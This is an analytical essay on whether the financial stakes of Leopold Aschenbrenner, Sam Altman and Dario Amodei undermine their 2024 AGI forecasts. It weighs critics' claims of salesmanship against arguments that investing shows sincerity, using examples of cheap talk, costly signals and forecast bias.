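# Do financial stakes make insiders' AGI forecasts less credible?

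## The 2024 forecasts and what their authors stood to gain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and several rivals are trying to build roughly that kind of system. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive influence where investors put money and what governments prepare for. Many of the best-known forecasts come from insiders, people who work or recently worked at a company building the most advanced models. Insiders see unreleased systems and research plans. They also usually have a stake, which is something they gain or lose if others believe the forecast, such as shares, fund fees, a fundraising round, a job or a reputation.

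In 2024 three insiders published widely read texts that put AGI, or something beyond it, within years. Many readers gave the forecasts less weight because the authors stood to profit. Readers' suspicion is not evidence for or against the claim that such a stake makes forecasts worse.

### Three dated claims

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Two months later, his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argued that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He more or less equated this with AGI, which he described as models as smart as PhDs or experts that can work alongside people as colleagues.

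Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth in computing power used for training and in the efficiency of training methods, and expected their combined effect to rise about 100,000-fold over four years. He also expected gains from giving models tools and letting them work as agents. An earlier jump of similar size had taken models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, so he expected another such jump by the end of 2027, followed by superintelligence by the end of the decade. He called this the single most likely scenario but warned of very large error bars. One of his nearer-term claims has two versions. In the June 2024 PDF, he predicts that machines will outpace "college graduates" by 2025/26, while on the essay's website he predicts that they will outpace "many college graduates", which is easier to satisfy.

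Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 23 September 2024 with *The Intelligence Age*, a much shorter post on his personal website. He wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", and added that it might take longer. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. VentureBeat, drawing on earlier OpenAI statements, defined it as AI "vastly smarter than humans". The date is also loose, since two thousand days from the post is March 2030 and five thousand is June 2038. VentureBeat noted that a thousand days is roughly 2.7 years, which made the forecast sound nearer than it was.

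In October 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what advanced AI might do for health, poverty and government. He avoided the term AGI and wrote of "powerful AI", by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. He set the question of timing aside without arguing for that date, and asked what would happen in the five to ten years after such a system existed.

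All three texts appeared while others reported that AI progress was levelling off or failing to produce financial returns. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) described an industry in "an epic debate" over whether AI could deliver on its promises. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

Only Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027, though the three texts are often grouped together as making that prediction. Altman gave a later date for a stronger kind of system. Amodei gave an earlier date, also for a system more capable than ordinary AGI, but he offered it as the early end of a range. The three also used different verbs to state their forecasts, and none attached a probability to his headline claim, which makes it hard to hold any of them accountable for a missed forecast.

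### The money around them

Aschenbrenner announced an investment firm at about the same time as the essay. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* episode, the host introduced him as launching one with anchor investments (early commitments that help to attract other investors) from Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The firm became Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that mostly bought shares in listed companies. Accounts of when it started disagree, largely because they date different events:

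- 6 May 2024: the legal entity came into existence in Delaware, about a month before the essay.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner announced the firm. Goldman (2025), in a profile for Fortune magazine, dates the launch to this moment, and on 23 June Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) already called him the founder of an AGI investment firm.
- July 2024: some accounts give this month, which matches no event in the fund's registration filings.
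- September 2024: Situational Awareness gives this as the founding date on its website. On 23 September the fund told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it was offering interests, with a $5 million minimum, and had sold none so far.
- 1 November 2024: the fund made its first sale of interests to investors.

When the essay came out, the firm had backers and a legal shell but had not yet sold any interests in the fund. Its purpose also seems to have been unsettled, since a report in The Information, which Caruso quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a firm for backing start-ups. Aschenbrenner's stake in June 2024 was therefore mostly the prospect of fees on money he still had to raise. That is a reason to take the conflict seriously, because the essay reached potential investors before they had decided whether to invest. By the end of the year, well before its later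 gains and its collapse in 2026, the fund held $254.8 million of US-listed shares, according to Situational Awareness LP's *Form 13F-HR* (2025).

Aschenbrenner already had personal money on the same idea. In the closing chapter he mentioned "going all-in leveraged long Nvidia in early 2023", an amplified bet on the main maker of AI chips. He also hinted at the end of the chapter on data centres that AI's effect on such shares was "still not even close to fully priced in". He disclosed his former OpenAI job in the essay's opening pages, but didn't mention his new firm or its four backers there or in the closing chapter. They appear on the website's About page, where he introduced himself as the firm's founder. Someone who read only the PDF could easily have missed the firm, which was his larger stake.

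Altman's post came out during an OpenAI funding round. TechSpot reported the forecast alongside the company's attempt to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion, and on 2 October, nine days after the post, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The essay probably did little to set the terms, though the timing looks bad, because Bloomberg had already reported talks at a valuation of $150 billion on 11 September. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* noted that Altman gave no particular reason for publishing when he did.

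Unusually for a chief executive, Altman had almost no shares in his own company to talk up. He told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the company described his only interest as an indirect one, through a fund at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. His OpenAI salary for 2023 was about $76,000. But two days after the post, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to restructure and give him equity for the first time (he told staff that there was no plan for a "giant" stake). He also chaired, and had invested in, the nuclear energy companies Helion and Oklo, and the post argued that the world needed far more chips and energy for AI. Altman mentioned none of this in the post, nor did he name OpenAI, though almost all readers must have known he ran it.

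Amodei named his job in the second sentence. He also explained that Anthropic had talked little about AI's benefits because he wanted to avoid looking like a propagandist, and because he thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", traders' slang for promoting what you already own. His introduction does not mention two relevant interests, his own shares and Anthropic's fundraising. The Information had reported in September that Anthropic was discussing a valuation of up to $40 billion with investors, compared with about $18 billion early in the year. Amazon invested another $4 billion in November 2024, Google reportedly added more than $1 billion in January 2025, and Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025. Amodei held an undisclosed number of founder's shares. After the March round, Forbes estimated the wealth of each of the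 seven co-founders at $1.2 billion.

| Author and date | Capital raised around the text | Personal holdings at the time | Disclosed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Fund: first sale in November 2024 | His new investment firm; a Nvidia bet from 2023 | Former OpenAI job and Nvidia bet; the firm on the website's About page |
| Altman, September 2024 | OpenAI: $6.6 billion in October 2024 | No direct OpenAI equity; energy investments | Nothing |
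| Amodei, October 2024 | Anthropic: $4 billion, over $1 billion and $3.5 billion, November 2024 to March 2025 | Founder's shares in Anthropic | Post as chief executive |

Two of the three circles, Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's, also overlapped. In his acknowledgements, Aschenbrenner thanked Avital Balwit, who by October 2025 was Amodei's chief of staff and, as Goldman reported, engaged to Aschenbrenner. He also thanked Carl Shulman, who became the fund's director of research. People in these circles share friends and employers as well as investments, so their forecasts are less independent than their number suggests.

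### Which way each stake pulls

Financial stakes do not all give people a reason to say that AGI is coming soon. Owning shares mostly does, because the price of an AI company rises if buyers come to believe that AGI is near, and the holder gains even if the belief turns out to be false. But someone who is still buying shares gains from other people's doubt. A fund manager who thinks AI shares are too cheap, and who still has cash to invest, would do best to keep quiet until the purchases are complete.

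Fund fees give managers two different incentives. According to FINTRX's *Situational Awareness LP*, the firm charges both a percentage of assets and a performance fee. The profile does not give its rates, but the traditional ones in the industry are 2% of assets and 20% of gains. At those rates, the manager of a $1 billion fund collects $20 million a year regardless of performance. This rewards attracting money, and a vivid early date for AGI attracts it. If the fund also gains $200 million, the manager collects another $40 million, which rewards being right about share prices rather than about AGI. A manager can make large gains on AI shares in a period when AGI fails to arrive, or lose heavily while it is arriving on schedule.

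Fundraising gives a company a more consistent incentive to forecast early dates, because investors will pay more for returns that are large and close. It also gives the company some reason to keep the date vague, since a company that goes back to investors every year has to answer for last year's forecast. Altman took little risk of this kind with "few thousand days," and Amodei took more with 2026, though he hedged it.

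Salary is a weaker incentive. It mainly discourages employees from publicly contradicting their employer, and for Altman the sum was trivial. Reputation is probably a stronger incentive than outsiders assume, and whether it favors early or late forecasts depends on the audience. Among San Francisco AI researchers in 2024, forecasting an early date suggested that a person understood what was going on, whereas an academic could lose some respect for the same forecast. Aschenbrenner was open about this, writing that perhaps a few hundred people had "situational awareness", most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, and that he was one of them.

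### Bias, selection and influence

Each of the three authors had a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could make their forecast differ from what they would otherwise say. Having such a stake does not show that it changed the forecast. Showing that would require evidence of forecast bias, which is error that leans in one direction on average. For dates, bias is the mean of the forecast date minus the actual date.

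Suppose someone forecasts three events for 2026, 2028 and 2030, and they happen in 2029, 2029 and 2032. The errors are −3, −1 and −2 years, so the forecasts are two years too early on average, and a reader could correct this bias by adding two years to every date. A second forecaster with errors of −3, +3 and 0 also misses by two years on average, but the early and late errors cancel out, so there is no bias to correct by shifting the dates.

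This definition is hard to apply to AGI, because AGI is one event. If all three authors turn out to have predicted it too early, that is closer to one observation than to three, since they relied on much the same trends and talked to many of the same people. Comparing forecasters who have stakes with forecasters who don't avoids part of this problem. When both groups forecast the same event, the unknown outcome cancels out, so the gap between their average dates can be measured before AGI arrives. The gap shows how much earlier one group's forecasts are than the other's, but not which group is nearer the truth or why they differ.

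Selection and influence are competing explanations for why insiders might forecast earlier AGI dates than everyone else. Selection means that people who already expect AGI soon take the jobs and investments that will pay off if it comes. Influence means that holding a financial stake changes what a person believes or says about when AGI will arrive.

Selection can bias insider forecasts even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose five people predict AGI in 2028, 2032, 2036, 2040 and 2044, and it arrives in 2036. Their average forecast is correct. But if the two with the earliest dates go to work at AI companies, the average insider forecast is 2030, six years early, even though nobody has changed their forecast. Working at an AI company also gives people real information, so those who change their forecasts after joining may have a good reason. To an outside observer, that change would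 look the same as one caused by incentives.

If anything separates a forecaster's belief from his financial interest, it is the order of events. Aschenbrenner seems to have held his belief before he had a fund. He dated his Nvidia bet to early 2023, and recalled writing "THE TAKEOFF HAS STARTED" on his whiteboard that March. A former colleague told Goldman about a talk he gave to OpenAI staff that previewed themes of the essay. Some of this is his own recollection from 2024, and by the time of the talk he already worked for a company with its own stake. The evidence counts against the idea that he invented the forecast to sell the fund, but it does not settle whether the prospect of a fund made the published version more confident.

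The sums at stake have since grown much larger. Aschenbrenner's fund managed about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026 and lost about $35 billion that month.

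## The view that the forecasts were sales talk

Many people who doubted the 2024 forecasts treated them as advertising. A property developer who says house prices are about to rise may well be right, but would probably say so in a flat market too, so a buyer learns little from hearing it. The doubters thought much the same of an executive who raises money on the promise of AGI.

### Why a forecast that sells may carry little information

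Game theorists use the term cheap talk for a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker if it proves false. Cheap talk can still inform a listener who wants the same outcome as the speaker. For example, a friend who tells you which café she is waiting in has no reason to lie. But if predicting that AGI is near raises money and missing the date carries no penalty, an executive who privately expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2050 both have a reason to say 2028. Investors cannot tell from the forecast which of the two believes it.

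A made-up example shows how much this matters. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. A researcher with nothing to sell would announce that it is near 90% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the researcher's announcement should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 53%. A chief executive in the middle of a funding round would make the same announcement 90% of the time if AGI were near and 80% of the time if it were not, so the executive's announcement should raise the estimate from 20% to only 22%.

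With these numbers, the reader can more or less ignore the executive's forecast but has no reason to believe the opposite, since the forecast still raises the reader's estimate slightly, from 20% to 22%. An admission that hurts the speaker is stronger evidence. If the same executive said that AGI was not near, the reader's estimate should fall from 20% to 11%. Trent Kannegieter relied on admissions of this kind in *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024), a critique of Aschenbrenner's essay. He cited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called false outputs "an inherent feature" of language models, and pointed out that Pichai had every incentive to be bullish. He also cited Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had said that the company's unreleased models were not far ahead of the free ones.

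The weak premise is that there is no penalty for missing a date. This was nearly true of the 2024 texts, whose dates were loose or hedged. But a company that goes back to its investors every year does face some penalty for a miss, and even a small, delayed penalty would make the forecasts somewhat more informative than the 22% example suggests.

### What critics wrote about Altman and Amodei

The charge of salesmanship predated the essays. In spring 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The Sam Altman Playbook* that Altman was "on a tour to raise money and raise valuations". OpenAI had no major new product to show at the time, so in Marcus's account Altman was selling hope. Marcus objected mostly to Altman's confidence. Altman had told a Stanford audience that every year for many years would bring dramatically more capable systems, without discussing the unsolved problems that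 might prevent it.

David Karpf made the fullest case against *The Intelligence Age* in *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* (2024). Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, published it in The Atlantic on 4 October, two days after OpenAI announced its funding round. He argued that the company's valuation made sense once people realised that its "primary product isn't technology. It's stories." His main example was Altman's post, which he placed in a line of Silicon Valley promises, from the dot-com boom to nanotechnology and cryptocurrency, that investors who spent billions now would make trillions later. He also noted that Altman's big successes had come from connecting start-ups with investors and owed little to technical invention.

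Karpf also based his case on the state of the technology. He wrote that for most people it appeared to have plateaued since GPT-4, that chatbots still confidently stated falsehoods, and that many computer scientists thought AGI needed several more breakthroughs. Apart from its opening, most of the article would hold up without the funding round.

Other writers gave the funding round less weight or had a different complaint. In *An AI Call to Arms*, M.G. Siegler listed several possible reasons for the timing of Altman's post, including the round, the launch of OpenAI's o1 model and some free time. Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, called the round "a group delusion", but he was criticizing the company's finances. He estimated that OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar it earned, and he thought its revenue target of $100 billion by 2029 was absurd. A company can lose money and still be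 right about when AGI will arrive, so Zitron's criticism is at best indirect evidence about Altman's forecast.

Amodei's essay drew similar criticism within days. Kylie Robison's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024), in The Verge, called it "a pitch for investors" and said AI executives had "mastered the art of grand promises before massive fundraising", citing Altman's post as the precedent. Robison attributed the timing to competition, since Sutskever had started a rival company and Murati was rumoured to be doing the same. Quartz opened its report by joking that Anthropic could fix everything once it had found a few more billion dollars.

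The timing is weaker evidence than these articles suggest. Anthropic raised money repeatedly that winter, so an essay published on almost any day would have come shortly before a fundraising announcement. To show that the fundraising prompted the essay, critics would need further evidence, such as a draft that Anthropic held back for the round or a pitch document that quoted the essay, and none of these critics offered any.

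The AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (December 2024), a report by the journalist Brian Merchant, describes AGI as a driver of investment and a tool for marketing and recruitment. Merchant traces this commercial use back to the field's name. The computer scientist John McCarthy recalled coining "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. Yet Merchant does not conclude that executives were lying. In 2019 Altman told a laughing audience that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make a return for investors, and Merchant sees no reason to doubt that he meant it. A sincere forecast can therefore still serve as marketing, and showing that AGI talk attracts capital does not establish what the speaker believes.

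### Would anyone advertise with catastrophe?

Defenders of the forecasters reply that companies do not usually promote a product by saying that it might destroy humanity, and people in AI companies have said this for years. In a line quoted by Merchant, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Aschenbrenner wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. Such warnings invite regulation and frighten customers. By 2026 they had done lasting harm to the industry's image, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, which attributes the public's disdain for AI partly to the builders' own statements that it was imminent and dangerous.

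Critics answer that calling a technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Marcus described Altman's formula as a mix of mysticism, apocalyptic warning and hints at vast fortunes, in which the warning makes the product seem momentous. Merchant argues that when OpenAI was starting out as a small rival to Google, it gained friendly headlines and idealistic researchers by saying that someone careful had to build superintelligent AI before Google did. In a 2015 email about the launch, Elon Musk told his co-founders that there was "a lot of value" in having the public root for them. The business journalist Allison Morrow, whom Belshaw quotes, later responded to Amodei's warnings about jobs by comparing him to the head of a soda company announcing that soda-making technology had become so good that it would ruin the global economy.

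This answer is plausible for OpenAI's early years, when it was competing for researchers and attention. It is less convincing in general, because if promises and warnings are both marketing, almost nothing an executive says could be evidence against it. The critics also disagree about what sells. Robison thought Amodei had turned to utopia because safety "isn't a thrilling pitch deck subject", while Merchant treated safety as one of OpenAI's most useful selling points. Both could be right if warnings of danger attract recruits and reporters while promises of abundance attract investors.

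A better test is whether a company accepts rules that go against its interests. Karpf wrote that Altman spoke warmly of regulation in general, while OpenAI's response to actual proposals seemed to be "no, not like that". If so, Altman's warnings about AI also required no sacrifice from the company.

### The objections to Aschenbrenner

The first critics of Aschenbrenner's essay wrote before most people had heard of his fund. The day after the essay came out, Marcus attacked its central graph in *AGI by 2027?*. He argued that GPT-4 was not equivalent to a smart high-schooler, since it did some things better, some worse and very few reliably. He called the scale that matched computing power to human school grades close to make-believe. He also argued that progress was already behind the graph's projection, because no 2024 model had improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on the best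 models of 2020. Marcus did not mention the fund, and he agreed with Aschenbrenner that society was badly unprepared for AGI. On 25 June the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) also disputed the forecast on its merits, explaining why he did not expect an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress) in this decade or perhaps ever.

Writing for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kannegieter told readers that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on his thesis, and that "financial incentives to increase AI hype" were one reason to scrutinise it. Kannegieter argued that the models of mid-2024 could not reason about unfamiliar problems, citing a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Kannegieter added that high-quality public training data might run out around 2028, and that Aschenbrenner had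 used the word "hallucination" only once in 165 pages, although an AI researcher that invents results would be useless. Kannegieter treated the financial stake as a reason to check the argument, but based the verdict on the forecast date entirely on these technical objections.

The most direct reaction to the fund came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which Aschenbrenner had been active and many of whose members worry about dangerous AI. In 2024 Chana Messinger started a discussion of the fund on the movement's online forum. Messinger mainly worried that Aschenbrenner and his investors would now profit from faster progress towards AGI, even at the expense of safety, and that the fund would add to a race between the United States and China. Messinger also credited him with giving up OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and thought his influence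 on governments would probably matter more than his investments.

One commenter called it "sus" (suspicious) to tell people that AGI was coming soon while starting a firm that would benefit if they believed it. The commenter meant this as a warning flag rather than a dismissal of the forecast, said the conflict of interest was not necessarily bad, and granted that there were good arguments for investing in line with one's beliefs. Aschenbrenner's priorities troubled the commenter more, because running a hedge fund seemed an odd choice for someone who thought superintelligence was both near and dangerous. Another participant predicted that the fund's publications would leave out key details or play down developments in which it had not managed to invest.

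Messinger and the commenter who wrote "sus" were concerned about what Aschenbrenner would do and publish next, when his advice to governments might also benefit his trading positions. Neither argued that the fund made AGI by 2027 less likely.

The harshest personal criticism came in October 2025, when the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Goldman quoted several of Aschenbrenner's former OpenAI colleagues without naming them. One said that many people agreed with his arguments but disapproved of "raising money based off AGI hype, even if the hype is justified". Another said that either he had stopped thinking the existential risk was a big deal or he was "arguably being disingenuous". A third said that some people who worried about AI risk thought he had sold out. Some former colleagues also wondered whether he had prepared the fund while still at OpenAI, because it followed his dismissal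 so quickly, though Goldman reports this only as speculation.

These are serious accusations, but they are poor evidence that Aschenbrenner's date was wrong. The colleague who spoke of justified hype objected to the profit but allowed that the forecast might be true. The other two doubted his concern about danger, but someone who stopped worrying about danger could still expect AGI in 2027. All three also spoke sixteen months after the essay, when they knew how much money the fund had attracted.

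### The argument against deferring to insiders

The most careful argument for a heavy discount applies to industry insiders in general, rather than to any of the three forecasts in particular. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published in December 2024, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor asked whether journalists and policymakers should defer to insiders' predictions about AI. They were responding to a sudden change in those predictions. Until that autumn, the industry had mostly said that scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power, would keep producing better models for years. Then news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into trouble with their next models. Within about a month, many insiders were saying that progress would instead come from inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer on each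 question.

Narayanan and his co-authors considered what might justify deference and found each reason weak:

- **Track record.** Industry leaders had been too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade.
- **Private information.** Insiders know how unreleased models perform. But many companies were close to the state of the art and some published their models openly, so the advantage was "at most a few months", which is minor in a three-year forecast. Insiders had long hinted at alarming secrets, yet when whistleblowers came forward, most of what they said about the models' safety was the same speculation as everyone else's.
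- **Expertise.** Universities had as much of it as companies. Forecasts of this sort relied on crude extrapolation of trends, which takes little technical skill, and business and social factors mattered at least as much as engineering.

They then argued that insiders have "an incentive to say things that are in their commercial interests" and a record of doing so. The order matters because a commercial incentive alone would not justify ignoring someone who knew far more than everyone else. If insiders know only slightly more, even a moderate incentive could cancel that advantage.

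The argument about private information is the strongest part of this view. It works better against Aschenbrenner's forecast, which looked about three years ahead, than against Amodei's "as early as 2026", which was only fifteen months away when he wrote it. A three-month lead in private information would have covered a fifth of that period. The argument from track record is weaker. It uses a single example, self-driving cars, chosen with hindsight, and the authors themselves said that someone should analyse all of prominent insiders' predictions from the previous ten years.

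The best-known example given by Narayanan and his co-authors is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He was probably the most prominent believer in scaling. In November 2024, by then running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, he told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery". They pointed out that at OpenAI he had an incentive to talk up scaling, because the company needed to raise money for it. At Safe Superintelligence he had to persuade investors that a company with much less capital could compete. "Perhaps that is why," they suggested, he was now talking about the limits of data as if this were a new discovery.

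The example is attractive because it follows one person through a change in financial stake, whereas people with different jobs may have held different beliefs all along. His account also changed in the direction you would expect from his new interest. But several companies had just reported disappointing results from larger models, and an honest scientist might have changed his mind for that reason alone.

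Altman and Amodei, whose companies still depended on scaling, did not change theirs. *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, an AFP report from that period published by Hürriyet Daily News, quotes Altman's post of 14 November, "There is no wall", and Amodei's remark that the rate of improvement suggested "2026 or 2027". So all three men said what suited their companies. The critics would predict this, but selection would also produce it, since a person who doubts scaling is more likely to leave a company that depends on it. According to Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, Sutskever still held in 2025 that the age of scaling was over. His financial interest had not changed back, so his consistency fits either explanation.

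Narayanan and his co-authors did not settle whether insiders believe what they say. Their account of Sutskever hints that he shaped his message for investors, but they also described insiders as living in a bubble and "readily consuming the hype they sell to the world", in which case the hype would have influenced insiders' own beliefs and they would not be deceiving anyone. They also called it premature to declare scaling dead and expected inference scaling to bring rapid gains in the short term, so they were not replacing the industry's forecast with a pessimistic one. They distrusted the new gloom about scaling as much as the earlier confidence, and advised people to stop treating insiders as better informed, whether the insiders were optimistic or pessimistic. Willison (2024) recommended the essay in a blog post of the same title, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, calling it the most insightful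 piece about AI he had seen in a long time.

### Whether the stake caused the disbelief

Critics who mentioned money made at least three different objections: that the date was wrong, that the author did not mean what he said, and that his financial stake would corrupt his advice.

| Critic | When | Forecaster | Date is wrong | Author is insincere | Stake will corrupt the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
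| Marcus | Spring 2024 | Altman | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marcus | June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Yes | No | No |
| Messinger and commenters | 2024 | Aschenbrenner | No | Some doubted his concern for safety | Yes |
| Kannegieter | August 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Yes | No | Only as a reason for scrutiny |
| Karpf | October 2024 | Altman | Yes | Implied | No |
| Robison in The Verge | October 2024 | Amodei | Doubted that AGI was possible | Implied | No |
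| Narayanan and colleagues | December 2024 | Insiders in general | Called insiders overconfident | Left open | Yes |
| Former colleagues in Goldman | October 2025 | Aschenbrenner | No | Some | No, but they objected to the profit |

Open accusations of bad faith became sharper after 2024. In early 2025, Marcus wrote in *Breaking news AGI is not imminent* that Altman's confidence about building AGI gave him "Elizabeth Holmes vibes". Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos and went to prison for defrauding investors. That March, Tom Barfield's AFP report *Startups and academics clash* (2025) found that many researchers regarded the companies' claims as "marketing spin". Both pieces responded partly to newer statements, so they are weak evidence of how people read the 2024 texts at the time.

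The critics who thought the date was wrong mostly added the financial stake to doubts they already had. Marcus is the clearest case. He told Communications of the ACM that he had argued in a 2022 essay that scaling would not lead to AGI. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (2023), he wrote that everyone in the industry would like people to believe AGI was imminent because "it drives their stock prices and startup valuations". In the same piece, he repeated a complaint about false outputs that he said he had been making for 22 years. He used the money to explain why others kept making a claim he already rejected. Karpf and Kannegieter likewise gave technical reasons for doubt that would have applied to a forecast by someone with no stake.

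Good evidence that a financial stake caused disbelief would come from a reader who accepted a forecast and dropped it on learning about the money, or from two similar groups of readers, only one of which knew about it. None of the published critics from 2024 described such a change of mind. They are also unusual readers, because people who write articles about AI tend to have views on it already. A casual reader who learned of Aschenbrenner's fund and stopped reading would have left no record. Messinger's discussion comes closest to a reaction to the stake itself, but the people in it mostly questioned Aschenbrenner's priorities rather than his date for AGI.

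## The view that a stake shows sincerity

Some readers took Aschenbrenner's fund as evidence that he meant what he wrote, because they thought he had invested in AI when he already expected AGI soon. If they were right, his beliefs led to the conflict of interest, and readers who discounted his forecast because of it were penalising him for acting on those beliefs.

A short 2024 exchange on an online forum about AI risk included both readings of Aschenbrenner's financial stake. One user, who admitted not having watched his interview or read the long posts about it, asked, "Is this not just a dude tryna make a buck here?" The user argued that if someone starts a fund to profit from orange dogs while writing essays about how great orange dogs are, people should ignore what that person says about orange dogs. Someone who had private dealings with Aschenbrenner replied that he was not just trying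 to make money, though he might be doing that too. Another user pointed out that he had turned down close to a million dollars in OpenAI equity. Someone else agreed that incentives matter, but noted that critics could just as easily attack a forecaster who had not invested by asking why he wouldn't bet on something he claimed to believe.

That last reply is a good objection to the orange-dog rule. If investing and not investing both count against a forecaster, a reader can learn nothing from either.

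### What makes a bet informative

A costly signal is an act that would be expensive for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. Someone who doubts that AGI is near loses almost nothing by saying that it is, but he should expect to lose money if he stakes his savings on it.

How much a bet reveals about someone's beliefs depends on its terms. Suppose a bet pays an amount G if AGI arrives by a certain date and loses an amount L if it doesn't. A person who gives AGI a probability p of arriving by then expects to profit only if pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). So someone who risks $100,000 to win $300,000 reveals a probability above 25%, assuming they are betting their own money to make a profit. If they risk only $10,000 to win the same $300,000, the threshold drops to about 3%, and the bet will attract people who think AGI is very unlikely to arrive by that date.

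A stake shows sincerity only if the bettor would bear the loss himself and the bet is about AGI. Both conditions are doubtful in Aschenbrenner's case.

Aschenbrenner's supporters did think he was risking a great deal. In October 2025 a spokesperson for the fund told Goldman that he had "almost all of his net worth invested in the fund". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described the fund as Aschenbrenner's way of earning credibility in finance by backing his views with his own money. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, compared him to the few people who foresaw the collapse of the American subprime mortgage market.

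Douglas is Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate, and Duncan invested in the fund and advises it, so neither is neutral. They probably know what Aschenbrenner thinks better than his critics do, but a reader who distrusts interested speakers has little reason to trust these two. Duncan did acknowledge that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong".

### The refused equity and the change of mind

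Praise from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more useful evidence because he disagreed with much of the essay and worried that the new fund would make the situation worse. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he credited Aschenbrenner with standing up for his beliefs "even at great personal cost".

The clearest cost to Aschenbrenner was his OpenAI equity. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI fired him just before his first shares were due to vest, then offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, also put his equity at risk by not signing. Aschenbrenner's refusal is good evidence that he cared about something besides money, most likely his freedom to criticise the company.

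It is much weaker evidence about when he expected AGI. Someone who thinks OpenAI is about to build AGI should value its shares more highly than someone who doesn't, so a sceptic would have found them easier to give up. Aschenbrenner may also have had a financial reason to keep his freedom to speak. His investment firm existed as a legal entity within weeks of his dismissal, and a 2% annual fee on the roughly $225 million he later raised would bring in $4.5 million a year. There is no evidence that he made this calculation, and in April 2024 he could not have been sure of raising the money.

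The history of his views is stronger evidence for selection, because he had not always expected AGI soon:

- **2021:** He graduated from Columbia University, and seems still to have held long timelines, meaning that he expected AGI to be a long way off.
- **February 2022:** He went to work for the FTX Future Fund, a charity that paid for AI governance research among other things. It collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it.
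- **Early 2023:** By his own account, he made his leveraged bet on Nvidia.
- **2023:** He joined OpenAI, where he spent about a year.
- **April to June 2024:** OpenAI fired him, and he set up the firm and published the essay.

He therefore changed his mind between 2021 and early 2023, at least a year before he had a fund to promote. He probably did so before he worked at OpenAI, although the Nvidia bet and the job are too close together to be certain of the order. He could also have been persuaded by his colleagues at the charity, who took AI risk seriously, or by OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which changed many people's expectations.

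This timing is weaker evidence about how Aschenbrenner arrived at the date in the essay. According to Mowshowitz's notes on the podcast, he started to "feel the AGI" in 2023, but he could have felt that without settling on 2027. Between the Nvidia bet and the essay, he also spent a year among colleagues whose shares would gain from the same belief. OpenAI may therefore have influenced the details of his view even if selection explains the general view.

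### The fund from 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner started his fund with about $225 million, some of it from the Collison brothers, Friedman and Gross. The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called out of it* also lists the trading firm Jane Street as a backer. He mostly avoided the companies that build AI models. According to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026), the fund bought shares in their suppliers, such as data-centre operators, memory-chip makers and power companies.

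The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by that October. In the first half of 2026 it gained 439%. Hu (2026) puts the total return from launch to that point at 1,551% in *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金*, a Tencent News account of the fund's rise and fall. That return would have turned the original $225 million into about $3.7 billion, so most of the fund's eventual size came from money that investors added later and the gains on it.

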